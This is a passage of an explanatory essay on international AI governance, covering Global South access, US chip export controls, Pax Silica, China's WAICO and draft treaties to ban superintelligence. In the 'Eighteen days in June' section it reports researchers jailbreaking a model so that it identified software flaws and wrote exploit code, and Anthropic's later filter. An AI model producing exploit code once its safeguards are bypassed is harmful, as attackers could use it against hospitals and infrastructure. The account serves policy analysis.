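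Some officials object to the timing of regulation as well as its content. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning." He thought countries first need a chance to take part in the AI economy.

This objection is strong against general laws that apply to a clinic's software or a small company's chatbot, because a large firm can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over millions of customers but a start-up in Ulaanbaatar cannot. It is much weaker against rules that cover only the most capable models. Most countries have no company that could train one, so a duty to test such models before release would cost them almost nothing. India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which Cai and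 Guan classify as seeking control over their own technology and rules, have more reason to fear that limits on frontier AI will later restrict them.

Part of the problem also comes from developing countries. In 2023, a robotics society in Kenya proposed a bill that would have required licences for work on AI and robotics, and critics feared that this would hold back innovation.

### Dependence on foreign models and computers

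Many governments care less about the rules than about who owns the technology. Cai and Guan report that all of Africa has about 260 data centres, compared with 4,438 in the United States. They put private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, the second AI power. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that training a leading model could cost $1 billion by 2027, while only 37 per cent of Africans use the internet.

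Countries in this position rent computers abroad and use models that foreign companies trained largely on foreign data. The models may work poorly in local languages, and the owners can raise prices or withdraw access. Foreign governments can also restrict supply. In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Brazil and three other countries, but exempted American companies, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

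Developing countries and their supporters propose several remedies. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked at the New Delhi summit for a $3 billion global fund to build basic AI capacity, and said the future of AI could not be left to "a handful of countries" (AFP in Malay Mail, *UN chief warns AI cannot be left to 'whims of a few billionaires'*, 2026). The sum is about 1 per cent of what American private investors put into AI in 2025, so it could pay for training and shared facilities but could not come close to ending dependence.

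The Southern coalitions want public computing centres. They also ask governments to apply "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate agreements under which every country has duties, but those that did most to cause the problem and can best afford to act have greater ones. Guterres also compared AI with climate change in September, when he said that developing countries should have an equal voice on both.

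At the first summit of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an Iranian diplomat called for fair, non-discriminatory and affordable access to computing power and models for all countries, and criticised "unilateral coercive measures", according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Iran has long argued in similar terms about uranium enrichment. Article IV of the NPT gives that argument some legal support, but no comparable article exists for AI.

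### What New Delhi left out

Some of the sharpest criticism of the New Delhi declaration came from the Global South. James Görgen, a Brazilian policy specialist, argues in CircleID's *AI: The Squandered Opportunity in India* that it did not change the existing distribution of power. Its programmes are voluntary, it contains no provision on technology transfer or the market power of the largest companies, and it does not mention developing countries or the Global South. It relies on cooperation between governments, companies and other groups, with no central role for the United Nations. Görgen expects companies to dominate any such arrangement, because nobody without billions of dollars can negotiate with them as an equal. Brazil's president, Lula da Silva, disliked the omission of the UN and hesitated to sign, but Brazil endorsed the text at the last minute.

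Singh and colleagues at Carnegie India are more positive about the summit. They think it established development as a proper basis for organising global cooperation on AI, and showed that a Southern host could set terms that China, Russia and the United States would all accept. They point to the summit's charter on sharing basic AI resources, but that too is voluntary, and only 25 countries and organisations endorsed it.

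Both accounts can be right. The United States had refused to sign a non-binding statement in Paris and would hardly have accepted compulsory technology transfer a year later, so the vague wording probably made such broad support possible. India could have chosen a stronger text with fewer signatures, as critics of the NPT did when they negotiated the nuclear ban treaty.

### Who speaks for the South?

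China presents its Shanghai organisation, WAICO, as an answer to these complaints. Hao and Liu concede that a country with China's lead could try to turn it into a monopoly, but they argue that Beijing is supplying public goods instead. They cite a resolution on building AI capacity in poorer countries, which China proposed to the General Assembly in 2024 and 143 countries co-sponsored. President Xi Jinping opened the Shanghai conference by calling for "just and equitable" governance and warning against defining national security too broadly. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* reads this as a rebuke of American policy.

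China's promises so far are modest. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If 130 countries shared them equally, each would get about eight places a year. The founding agreement commits members to broad aims, such as making AI beneficial, safe and fair, as summarized in Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

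The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization include Brazil, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Russia, but no member of the G7 or the EU. When China ratified the agreement in November, its foreign ministry counted 38 founding members (Mchunu 2026, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*). That is about a fifth of the UN's members and fewer than half as many countries as endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Beijing has also invited Washington to join (UA.News, *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*), so it does not describe the organization as one only for the Global South.

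Southern critics also object to Chinese companies. The civil-society coalitions blame American and Chinese corporations alike, and estimate that together they control over 90 per cent of the world's AI data-centre capacity. Segun and colleagues describe both countries' activities in Africa as something like a "digital land grab", and cite Huawei's plan to spend $430 million on data centres there. Even Cai and Guan, at Fudan University in Shanghai, group China with the United States and the EU as an advanced power whose technology and rules put pressure on others, and leave it out of their classification of Southern states.

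China may still be sincere, since American chip restrictions hurt it and it shares the South's interest in open access. But its interests could change, as they did when it joined the NPT as a nuclear-weapon state after years of condemning the treaty.

On 20 February 2026, during its own summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that secures the supply of chips and other materials for AI. Its rival Pakistan helped to found WAICO. Schoemaker (2026) argues in *The Politics of Inevitability* that such offers reduce poorer states to choosing which bloc's approach to endorse, when they could shape their own. States can still endorse more than one approach, though. Brazil endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February and signed the Shanghai agreement in July, and both Chinese and American officials have signed in New Delhi.

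Cai and Guan doubt that the Global South will become a third pole alongside Washington and Beijing, because its members need different things. They divide them into four groups:

- **Development first**, such as most African Union members, which want AI mainly for economic growth
- **Balancing rules**, such as the members of ASEAN, the South-East Asian association, which adapt outside rules to protect their own room for manoeuvre
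- **Seeking sovereignty**, such as India, Brazil and the Gulf states, which have the means to pursue their own technology and rules
- **Relying on outside frameworks**, such as Pacific and Caribbean island states, which work mainly through regional and UN bodies

They expect these groups to cooperate loosely on particular issues, such as the price of computing power, data in local languages, and open models, which anyone can download and adapt. If this expectation is right, no single government can promise the Global South's support for a rule on frontier AI.

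### The case for small forums

Many specialists doubt that a meeting of 193 governments could produce such a rule. Matthijs Maas, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks that small, informal groups of like-minded people can settle norms that later become the basis for wider agreements. Chesterman, who reviews Maas's 2025 book, observes that major institutions have usually come out of disasters, as the International Atomic Energy Agency did after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He recalls that when the UN discussed AI at a summit in 2024, there was neither the appetite nor the money for an ambitious new body.

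Others prefer to rely on the industry's own knowledge. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded American standards body that would check frontier models before they reach the US market. He based the proposal on FINRA, the private regulator of American stockbrokers. Schoemaker objects that such a body would answer only to Washington.

Small forums acted quickly. Within seven months of the Bletchley meeting, several countries had safety institutes and 16 companies had made commitments. But the results were fragile. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the United States turned its own into a centre for standards and innovation. The commitments were voluntary, and smaller members could not hold the two leading governments to the original purpose. Large forums can also start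 quickly. The UN held its first Global Dialogue a little over ten months after the General Assembly created it, though agreement there will be harder to reach.

Singh and colleagues count 15 uses of "AI safety" in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, 6 in the Paris statement and none in New Delhi's. American politics explains this decline at least as well as the size of the meetings does. Seoul had far fewer countries than Bletchley, but its declaration used the phrase almost as often. The sharp fall came after a change of government in the United States, which refused to sign the Paris statement and then signed New Delhi's, which omits the phrase.

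The best argument for small forums is that few countries develop frontier models, so any limit on these models needs the United States and China above all. By that standard the Seoul summit was badly designed, because it left out China as well as most of the world. Expertise is a weaker argument, because the leading companies know much less about how a false recording spreads before a vote in Kenya than about how their models work.

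On 25 September 2026, Washington and Beijing announced a regular dialogue, between just the two of them, on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets out both official texts, in which the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese government calls it the "AI Dialogue". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, so the title does not mean that the two governments are negotiating limits on systems far beyond human ability.

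*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries had promised another exchange by November. Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that their meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards he told Reuters that the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

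That would be a useful rule, and by Bessent's account two governments agreed on it in two months. But the Chinese statement promised more cooperation on AI, and neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). At the same gathering, Trump rejected any global regulation that might restrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

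Two governments can set up an alert system and restrain their own armed forces without asking anyone else, but to stop a company from training a model in a third country, they need that country to report its large data centres and allow inspections. A country such as Malaysia or Brazil would then have to enforce a rule it had no part in writing.

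## Are controls on chips and models already creating two classes of state?

The United States decides which countries may buy the most advanced American AI chips, and for 18 days in June 2026 it also barred all foreigners from using two of the most capable AI models. It imposed both restrictions through export controls, which are legal limits on sending goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. These controls are not based on a treaty, and Washington has changed them several times since 2022.

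### Where the computers are

The United States and China have most of the world's compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Clemens Fuest, president of the German economic research institute ifo, puts the American share of AI infrastructure at 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent and Europe's at less than 5 per cent, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). That leaves a small share for all other countries, including Japan, India and the Gulf states. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts the American share at about half, but it counts all data-centre capacity, including centres that run ordinary business software.

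Imran Khalid, a columnist in South Africa's Mail & Guardian, writes that only 32 countries host advanced data centres and that Africa and Latin America together have less than 3 per cent of global computing capacity. He names no source, but the second figure is consistent with Fuest's. The largest companies' building plans are unlikely to change this much. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) finds that North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region will host more than 90 per cent of those companies' projected AI capacity.

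Africa's few data centres are also unevenly spread. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) counts 64 in South Africa, 14 in Morocco and 13 in Egypt.

Export controls did little to cause the gap in computing power between rich and poor countries. Data centres are expensive and use a great deal of electricity, and much of West and Central Africa has daily blackouts. The controls matter more to countries that can afford large data centres, such as India, Brazil and the Gulf states, because a refused export licence can stop them from catching up.

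### Chip controls and the three tiers

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them, aiming to slow the modernisation of China's armed forces. It defined the chips by their processing power and how fast they exchange data with one another. A year later the department required licences for sales to more than 40 other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, largely to stop buyers there from passing chips on to China.

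On 15 January 2025, in its last week, the Biden administration issued a rule that covered the whole world. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion sorted countries into three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted allies | 18, including Britain, France, Japan and Taiwan | Few limits |
| Middle | Most of the world, including Brazil, India, Israel and Singapore | A quota for each country, with more for approved data-centre operators |
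| Countries of concern | China, Russia, Iran and others | Almost none |

No country in Africa or Latin America was in the top tier. The quota was about 50,000 leading chips per country up to 2027, far more than most developing countries were likely to order. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and no one can run the model without them.

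The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most of it was due to take effect. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened industry and reduced dozens of countries to "second-tier status". In December 2025 the same administration allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China, in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that officials could redraw the limits in this way, to suit industry, because Washington had never defined the military use of AI that the controls were meant to prevent.

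Washington has dropped its quotas for whole countries, but it still treats some countries in the old middle tier with suspicion, as its November 2026 licence rule for Indonesia, Brazil and three others shows. Countries can change position more easily in this system than under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose 1967 cutoff is fixed. The United Arab Emirates, for example, needed licences in 2023 but was a partner in an American supply-chain group by 2026. However, countries rise mainly by winning Washington's trust, which they can later lose.

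China restricts exports of materials that other countries' manufacturers need. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023 and for seven rare-earth metals in April 2025. In October 2025 it announced rules that would have applied to foreign factories using even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as American rules apply to some chips made abroad. After Trump and Xi met, China suspended the rules for a year. Its licensing system has no published tiers, but officials can approve one country's orders and delay another's. Indian carmakers warned of magnet shortages in 2025, although China's main dispute was with the United States.

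### Who belongs to Pax Silica

Pax Silica (Latin for "silicon peace"), the American-led group that India joined in February 2026, covers minerals, energy and data centres as well as chips, and aims to reduce dependence on China. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), by a Washington think tank, records seven founders in December 2025 and 25 signatories by August 2026. Paraguay signed in October, according to ABC Color's *Paraguay se une a Pax Silica* (2026), which makes 26:

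- **Europe**: Britain, Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, Norway, Portugal, Sweden and the European Union
- **Asia and Oceania**: Australia, India, Japan, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea
- **Middle East**: Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates
- **Americas**: the United States, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama and Paraguay

The Netherlands and Taiwan take part without having signed. No African country belongs, as van Rooyen pointed out in *South Africa's AI neutrality has not yet been tested* (2026). The members include India, the Philippines and much of Latin America, so the membership does not simply separate rich countries from poor ones. Kazakhstan and Singapore also belong to China's rival organisation, WAICO.

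The benefits of joining Pax Silica are uncertain. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* explains that the founding declaration does not appear to bind its signatories as a treaty would. The consultancy BowerGroupAsia, in *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*, expected members to gain advanced chips and relief from some export controls. The US Commerce Department issues the licences and membership guarantees nobody a chip, so Schoemaker overstates the group's power in writing that it already decides who may buy compute. But the group could acquire that role. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some observers see it as a "club" whose members could control the chokepoints in the chip supply chain.

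An inner circle is already forming. On 15 November 2026, ten participants signed a further declaration in San Francisco: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. No Latin American member signed. The declaration's text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The signatories plan working groups on supply chains and security, and they reaffirmed that they would cooperate in enforcing their rules on sensitive technologies. Their criteria for these technologies include whether they could give a hostile buyer a military advantage or "undue economic leverage". The economic criterion could justify restrictions meant to protect a commercial lead.

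Developing countries outside that circle have joined mostly for investment. Paraguay's president, Santiago Peña, said his country would go from consuming technology to producing it. The American company Crusoe Energy plans to build a data centre there with a local partner, using the country's hydroelectric power. Khalid warns that a country can host such a centre and still own none of the processing power, so that its electricity and water serve foreign customers. In the Philippines, the head of a state development agency said in May that Washington had asked for a planned industrial zone to operate under American law, with diplomatic immunity for American staff, and that Manila had refused. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, denied seeking immunity.

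### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of one AI model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, so that they could find weaknesses in software before attackers did.

Three days later, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access for all foreign nationals. According to *Anthropic's Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everybody. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this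 the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

The stated reason was national security, though Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get round its safeguards. They prompted it to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior White House official told Politico the administration had acted only after "begging them for hours to work with us".

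Close American allies got no exemption. Britain, a founding member of Pax Silica, asked for one at the G7 summit in France the following week, and Washington refused. Al Carns, a former British defence minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were trying out. European politicians called Washington's power to do this a "kill switch", and President Emmanuel Macron said that France would not buy models from these companies if someone could "flip the switch" overnight.

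India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called at the summit for "broad and inclusive" access to American models. His words were mild, but the United States had denied India technology before, when it withheld supercomputers and rocket technology. Membership of Pax Silica had not protected India either. The June order went further than those refusals in one respect, by cutting off a service that customers were already using.

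American critics thought the order was inconsistent. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, pointed out that the government was willing to sell advanced chips to China while denying Britain access to an American model. Others blamed Anthropic for advertising the danger. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes both.

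On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. Four days later it lifted the order altogether, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It had also promised the US government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about misuse and computing power for testing. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* links the government's decision to these commitments. Foreign partners in the Mythos programme still had to wait while Anthropic and the government discussed wider access.

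For those 18 days there were two classes, Americans and everyone else, although the shutdown hid the division until American organisations got their access back first. The European Union joined Pax Silica while its own citizens were still under the ban. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the signature on 25 June.

### How the nuclear supplier rules compare

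Nuclear exporters also wrote rules without consulting their customers, but fewer governments decide on AI controls. The Nuclear Suppliers Group changes its rules by consensus, whereas the US government can change its chip rules alone. In June it restricted a commercial model within hours of failing to reach agreement with one company. Allies mainly help enforce the controls. The Netherlands and Japan, for example, restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China.

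Buyers of nuclear technology could also cite Article IV of the NPT and accuse suppliers of breaking a promise. No country has received such a promise on AI. A country that loses access to chips or models can call this unfair, but it gave up nothing in exchange for access and has no legal claim. Excluded states therefore have less bargaining power than buyers of nuclear technology had.

Followers in AI have much better substitutes. India took more than twenty years to replace a Russian rocket engine, but a programmer who lost access to Fable 5 could immediately download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. No government can recall a downloaded copy. In June nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Washington to lift the order, arguing that Chinese open-weight models were "only months behind" the best American ones. That estimate is vague and came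 from people campaigning against the order. In Anthropic's tests, however, Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, reproduced the exploit code that had alarmed the government, which supports their argument on one narrow point.

Open models do not make a country independent. A country still needs chips to run them, and many more to train a successor, so chip controls still affect anyone who wants to do either on a large scale. The developers may stop publishing their best models. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, so a country that turns to them may be exchanging one dependence for another. Even a lag of a few months behind the best models can matter to a bank or hospital if attackers already have better tools.

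### Security, and what the controls teach

Chips are a natural target for controls because few companies can make the best ones, and inspectors can count them and follow shipments. Ben Buchanan, an American security scholar, argued that compute therefore gave the United States a lasting advantage that data did not. Controls also protect third parties, since a model that finds software flaws better than most experts could help criminals attack hospitals and power grids anywhere, and poorer countries often have weaker defences. Nye made a similar argument against new nuclear arsenals. A short suspension to check a reported flaw in a three-day-old model was therefore defensible.

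Sorting the users by nationality was much harder to defend. An American criminal could still have used the same trick, and a foreign hospital could not have used the model to protect itself. If the flaw was serious, the government should have suspended the model for everyone until the company fixed it. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe models, but wants it used through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Such a process would also let foreign governments judge whether the danger was real.

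The strategic benefit of chip controls is also limited. Gupta and Reddie note that Chinese companies trained strong models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that the rules allowed them to buy. Ukraine's army uses small AI models on cheap hardware far below any threshold. Controls on the best chips may slow the largest projects, but many military uses do not need those chips. The sale of H200 chips to China weakened the security argument further, because a government that takes a share of a technology's export revenue cannot easily persuade others that it is too dangerous to spread.

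Gupta and Reddie also argue that for the Global South this kind of security amounts to "enforced technological underdevelopment", which is too strong a description of the past four years. The quotas in the diffusion rule never took effect, and a lack of money and electricity has held back most African countries more than any American licence requirement has. But governments can draw conclusions from a restriction that has done them little harm so far. They have seen one American administration put most of the world in a middle tier without consulting it, and another cut off its closest allies on a Friday evening.

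The reactions suggest that countries will hedge rather than break away. Canada and the European Commission had announced plans for greater independence in AI before the June order, so the order cannot have caused those plans, though it gave their supporters a good example. India felt the effects of the order but still signed the San Francisco declaration five months later. Governments that resent American control still want American chips, much as countries that called the NPT unjust still wanted nuclear trade.

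This could become a problem if the United States later proposes international limits on the most dangerous AI. Governments that remember the June order might suspect that Washington wanted their reports on large data centres to identify its competitors. They could reasonably ask first for a guarantee that Washington would not cut off their access to the AI they were still allowed to use.

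## Would a norm against seeking superintelligence lock in today's leaders?

After the United States cut foreigners off from two American models in June 2026, other governments had reason to ask whether American proposals to limit AI would protect the world or the American lead. That depends on the proposal. Some would forbid everyone to build superintelligence, while others would let the leading states continue and deny the means to the rest. Those who called in 2026 to "pace" AI want the leaders to slow down together.

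### Nobody may build it

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a 2023 draft, proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI and borrowed principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The idea reached a wider public in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The ban would last until most scientists agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in", according to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser.

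The statement exempts no country, but it does not specify whose scientists must agree or whose public must consent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. If American opinion alone could meet the condition, one country's public could lift a ban that binds everyone.

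Some legislators have taken up the idea. The British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 that would ban superintelligence in Britain and commit the country to seeking an international ban, according to Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. Miotti runs ControlAI, which campaigns for such laws.

The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. It has published two versions of a draft treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a longer report.

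Both versions have the same core duty. No party may develop or deploy superintelligence, or seek to, and each must prevent such work in its territory. The report defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so both drafts use a stand-in, the amount of computation that goes into training a model. They count it in FLOP, meaning single arithmetic operations:

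- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP**, training a model is forbidden.
- **From 10²² to 10²⁴**, a developer must report the training in advance and accept monitoring.
- **Below 10²²**, developers need no permission.
- **Further training of an existing model** may not exceed 10²³.

Owners would also have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they would pass the monitoring threshold in about a week and the forbidden one in about two years.

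The two versions differ most on who would be in charge. The website draft sets up a 15-seat council. Five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, who are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, and ten go to members elected by region. No member has a veto and most decisions need a simple majority, so the elected members could outvote the five. The council sits below a conference in which every party has one vote.

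The November report proposes no such conference. Its council would start with only the United States and China, act only when both agree, and let either veto the technical staff. Inspectors from both countries would also have to approve in writing any training between the two thresholds, anywhere in the world. A university in Nairobi that wanted to train a Swahili model of that size would need permission from Washington and Beijing. Under the website draft, the university would instead report to an international agency and could go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days.

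Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council as realistic, arguing that any agreement needs both leading powers and that a few members can change the rules quickly. They expect to add other influential states later. They also say their council emulates the board that oversees nuclear inspections, though that board has 35 members.

Under both drafts, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries that had not joined. The website draft does not guarantee chipmaking equipment even to members, because approval would depend on the risk that the buyer might divert it or later leave. A state leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT, and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. The agreement would also be permanent from the start, so its members would never have the chance to bargain that NPT members had in 1995.

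### Leaders continue and others do without

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want the great powers to deter one another's bids for superintelligence by threatening sabotage. Their non-proliferation measures are meant to keep capable AI from terrorists and other "rogue actors", who could use it to hack computer systems or engineer viruses. Governments would track advanced chips and guard the weights of the strongest models, much as they account for bomb material.

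Hendrycks and colleagues do not propose denying AI to every country that is behind, and they criticise an American "Manhattan Project" that would seek a monopoly on superintelligence. But in practice, the states that make the chips and models would decide which buyers are safe, and they could use the same tools to keep chips from competitors as well as terrorists. The United States has already sorted countries by how far it trusts them when setting its chip controls.

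Other proposals distinguish between countries more openly. Scher and colleagues describe a strategy to "race ahead while slowing opponents", citing two essays from 2024. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that a coalition of democracies build a lead in AI, restrict its adversaries' access to chips, and share the benefits with countries that supported it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted an American-led alliance to develop superintelligence and offer its peaceful uses to countries that gave up their own projects. His model was Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that spread civil nuclear technology. The result would resemble the NPT without Article VI, because the countries building the technology would not promise to give up what they denied to others.

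### Leaders slow down together

By September 2026 Amodei was calling for restraint. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, September 2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, then asked for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address to world leaders.

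Governments have asked for less than a norm against seeking superintelligence. More than 20 leaders backed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which appeared on 21 September and called for mandatory testing and a possible international institution. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* noted that they did not directly propose a slowdown. The leaders anticipated the complaint about lock-in, adding that stronger oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

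Safety researchers could use the time gained by slowing down, so Miotti's objection that a slowdown "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat" is too strong. But a slower race can still end with somebody building superintelligence.

Pacing also doesn't settle who has to slow down. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only those two countries stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Leaders who agreed to slow down would therefore have a strong motive to slow everyone else too.

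### The gap in numbers

In this invented example, states A, B and C have AI capabilities of 100, 90 and 5 on an imaginary scale. Left alone, A and B would each add 20 points a year, and C would add 10 because it can copy some of their work. After five years, the position would be:

| Rule | A | B | C | Gap between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| No rule | 200 | 190 | 55 | 145 |
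| Ceiling of 100 for everyone | 100 | 100 | 55 | 45 |
| Nobody adds more than 10 points a year | 150 | 140 | 55 | 95 |
| Nobody grows by more than 10 per cent a year | 161 | 145 | 8 | 153 |
| Only A and B have licences, and C must stop at 20 | 200 | 190 | 20 | 180 |

The ceiling narrows the gap, the limit in points keeps it the same, and licences for the incumbents widen it more than having no rule would. C falls further behind even without a rule, so "lock-in" is a poor description of any proposal that merely fails to close the gap.

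The two limits on growth look equally fair but have very different effects. A ten per cent limit lets A, at 100, gain 10 points and C, at 5, gain only half a point, so it holds back C far more. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which the website draft cites as a precedent, had a similar problem. It fixed American, British and Japanese battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3. Many Japanese officers resented the lower figure, and Japan announced in 1934 that it was leaving.

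If only A and B slowed to 5 points a year and C faced no limit, A would reach 125 and C 55, and the gap would shrink to 70. This is the most literal version of leaders slowing down together, and it would benefit C. Leaders would also find it the hardest version to accept, because every other state could use the slowdown to catch up.

The ceiling in the table is simpler than the one MIRI proposes. Suppose new models may not exceed 60, but each state keeps what it already has. A would remain at 100 and C could not get past 60, so the gap would shrink from 95 to 40 and stay there for as long as the rule lasted.

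### What the leaders would keep

MIRI's drafts would let owners keep using some existing models that exceed the training limit for new ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, both above the proposed limit. Latecomers could use these two models as well, because their developers have published the weights. Latecomers would have no such right to closed models, because the website draft gives parties access to a model they did not train only if its owner agrees.

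Better methods might eventually let a latecomer match these models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that now takes 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would fit under the ceiling after about a year and a half. But the drafts restrict the research that produces such savings, with good reason, since the same savings would make superintelligence easier to build. The restricted subjects in the website draft include training methods for ordinary hardware, which would be especially useful to poorer countries.

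The leaders would also keep their chips, under inspection. Scher and colleagues considered having the chips destroyed but chose to preserve the safe use of existing models. The website draft gives inspectors supervised access to training data but doesn't require companies to share it with latecomers, so the leaders would keep that advantage too.

The leaders' advantage in talent would be less durable. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research, and a ban would stop them from doing so openly. Over decades, their skills would fade and some would retire.

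A limit on growth would let the incumbents keep using their models, chips, data and staff to improve their AI, though more slowly. Licences would help them much more, because protected companies could spend their profits on more chips and better researchers while their customers supplied more data.

### The charge of lock-in

A critic can accept that superintelligence is dangerous and still object to a uniform ban. Like the Baruch Plan, such a ban would leave the leaders far closer than anyone else to building the banned technology if it broke down. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country with chips might be able to break out quickly. In any later crisis, the United States and China could threaten to resume work, while Kenya could not.

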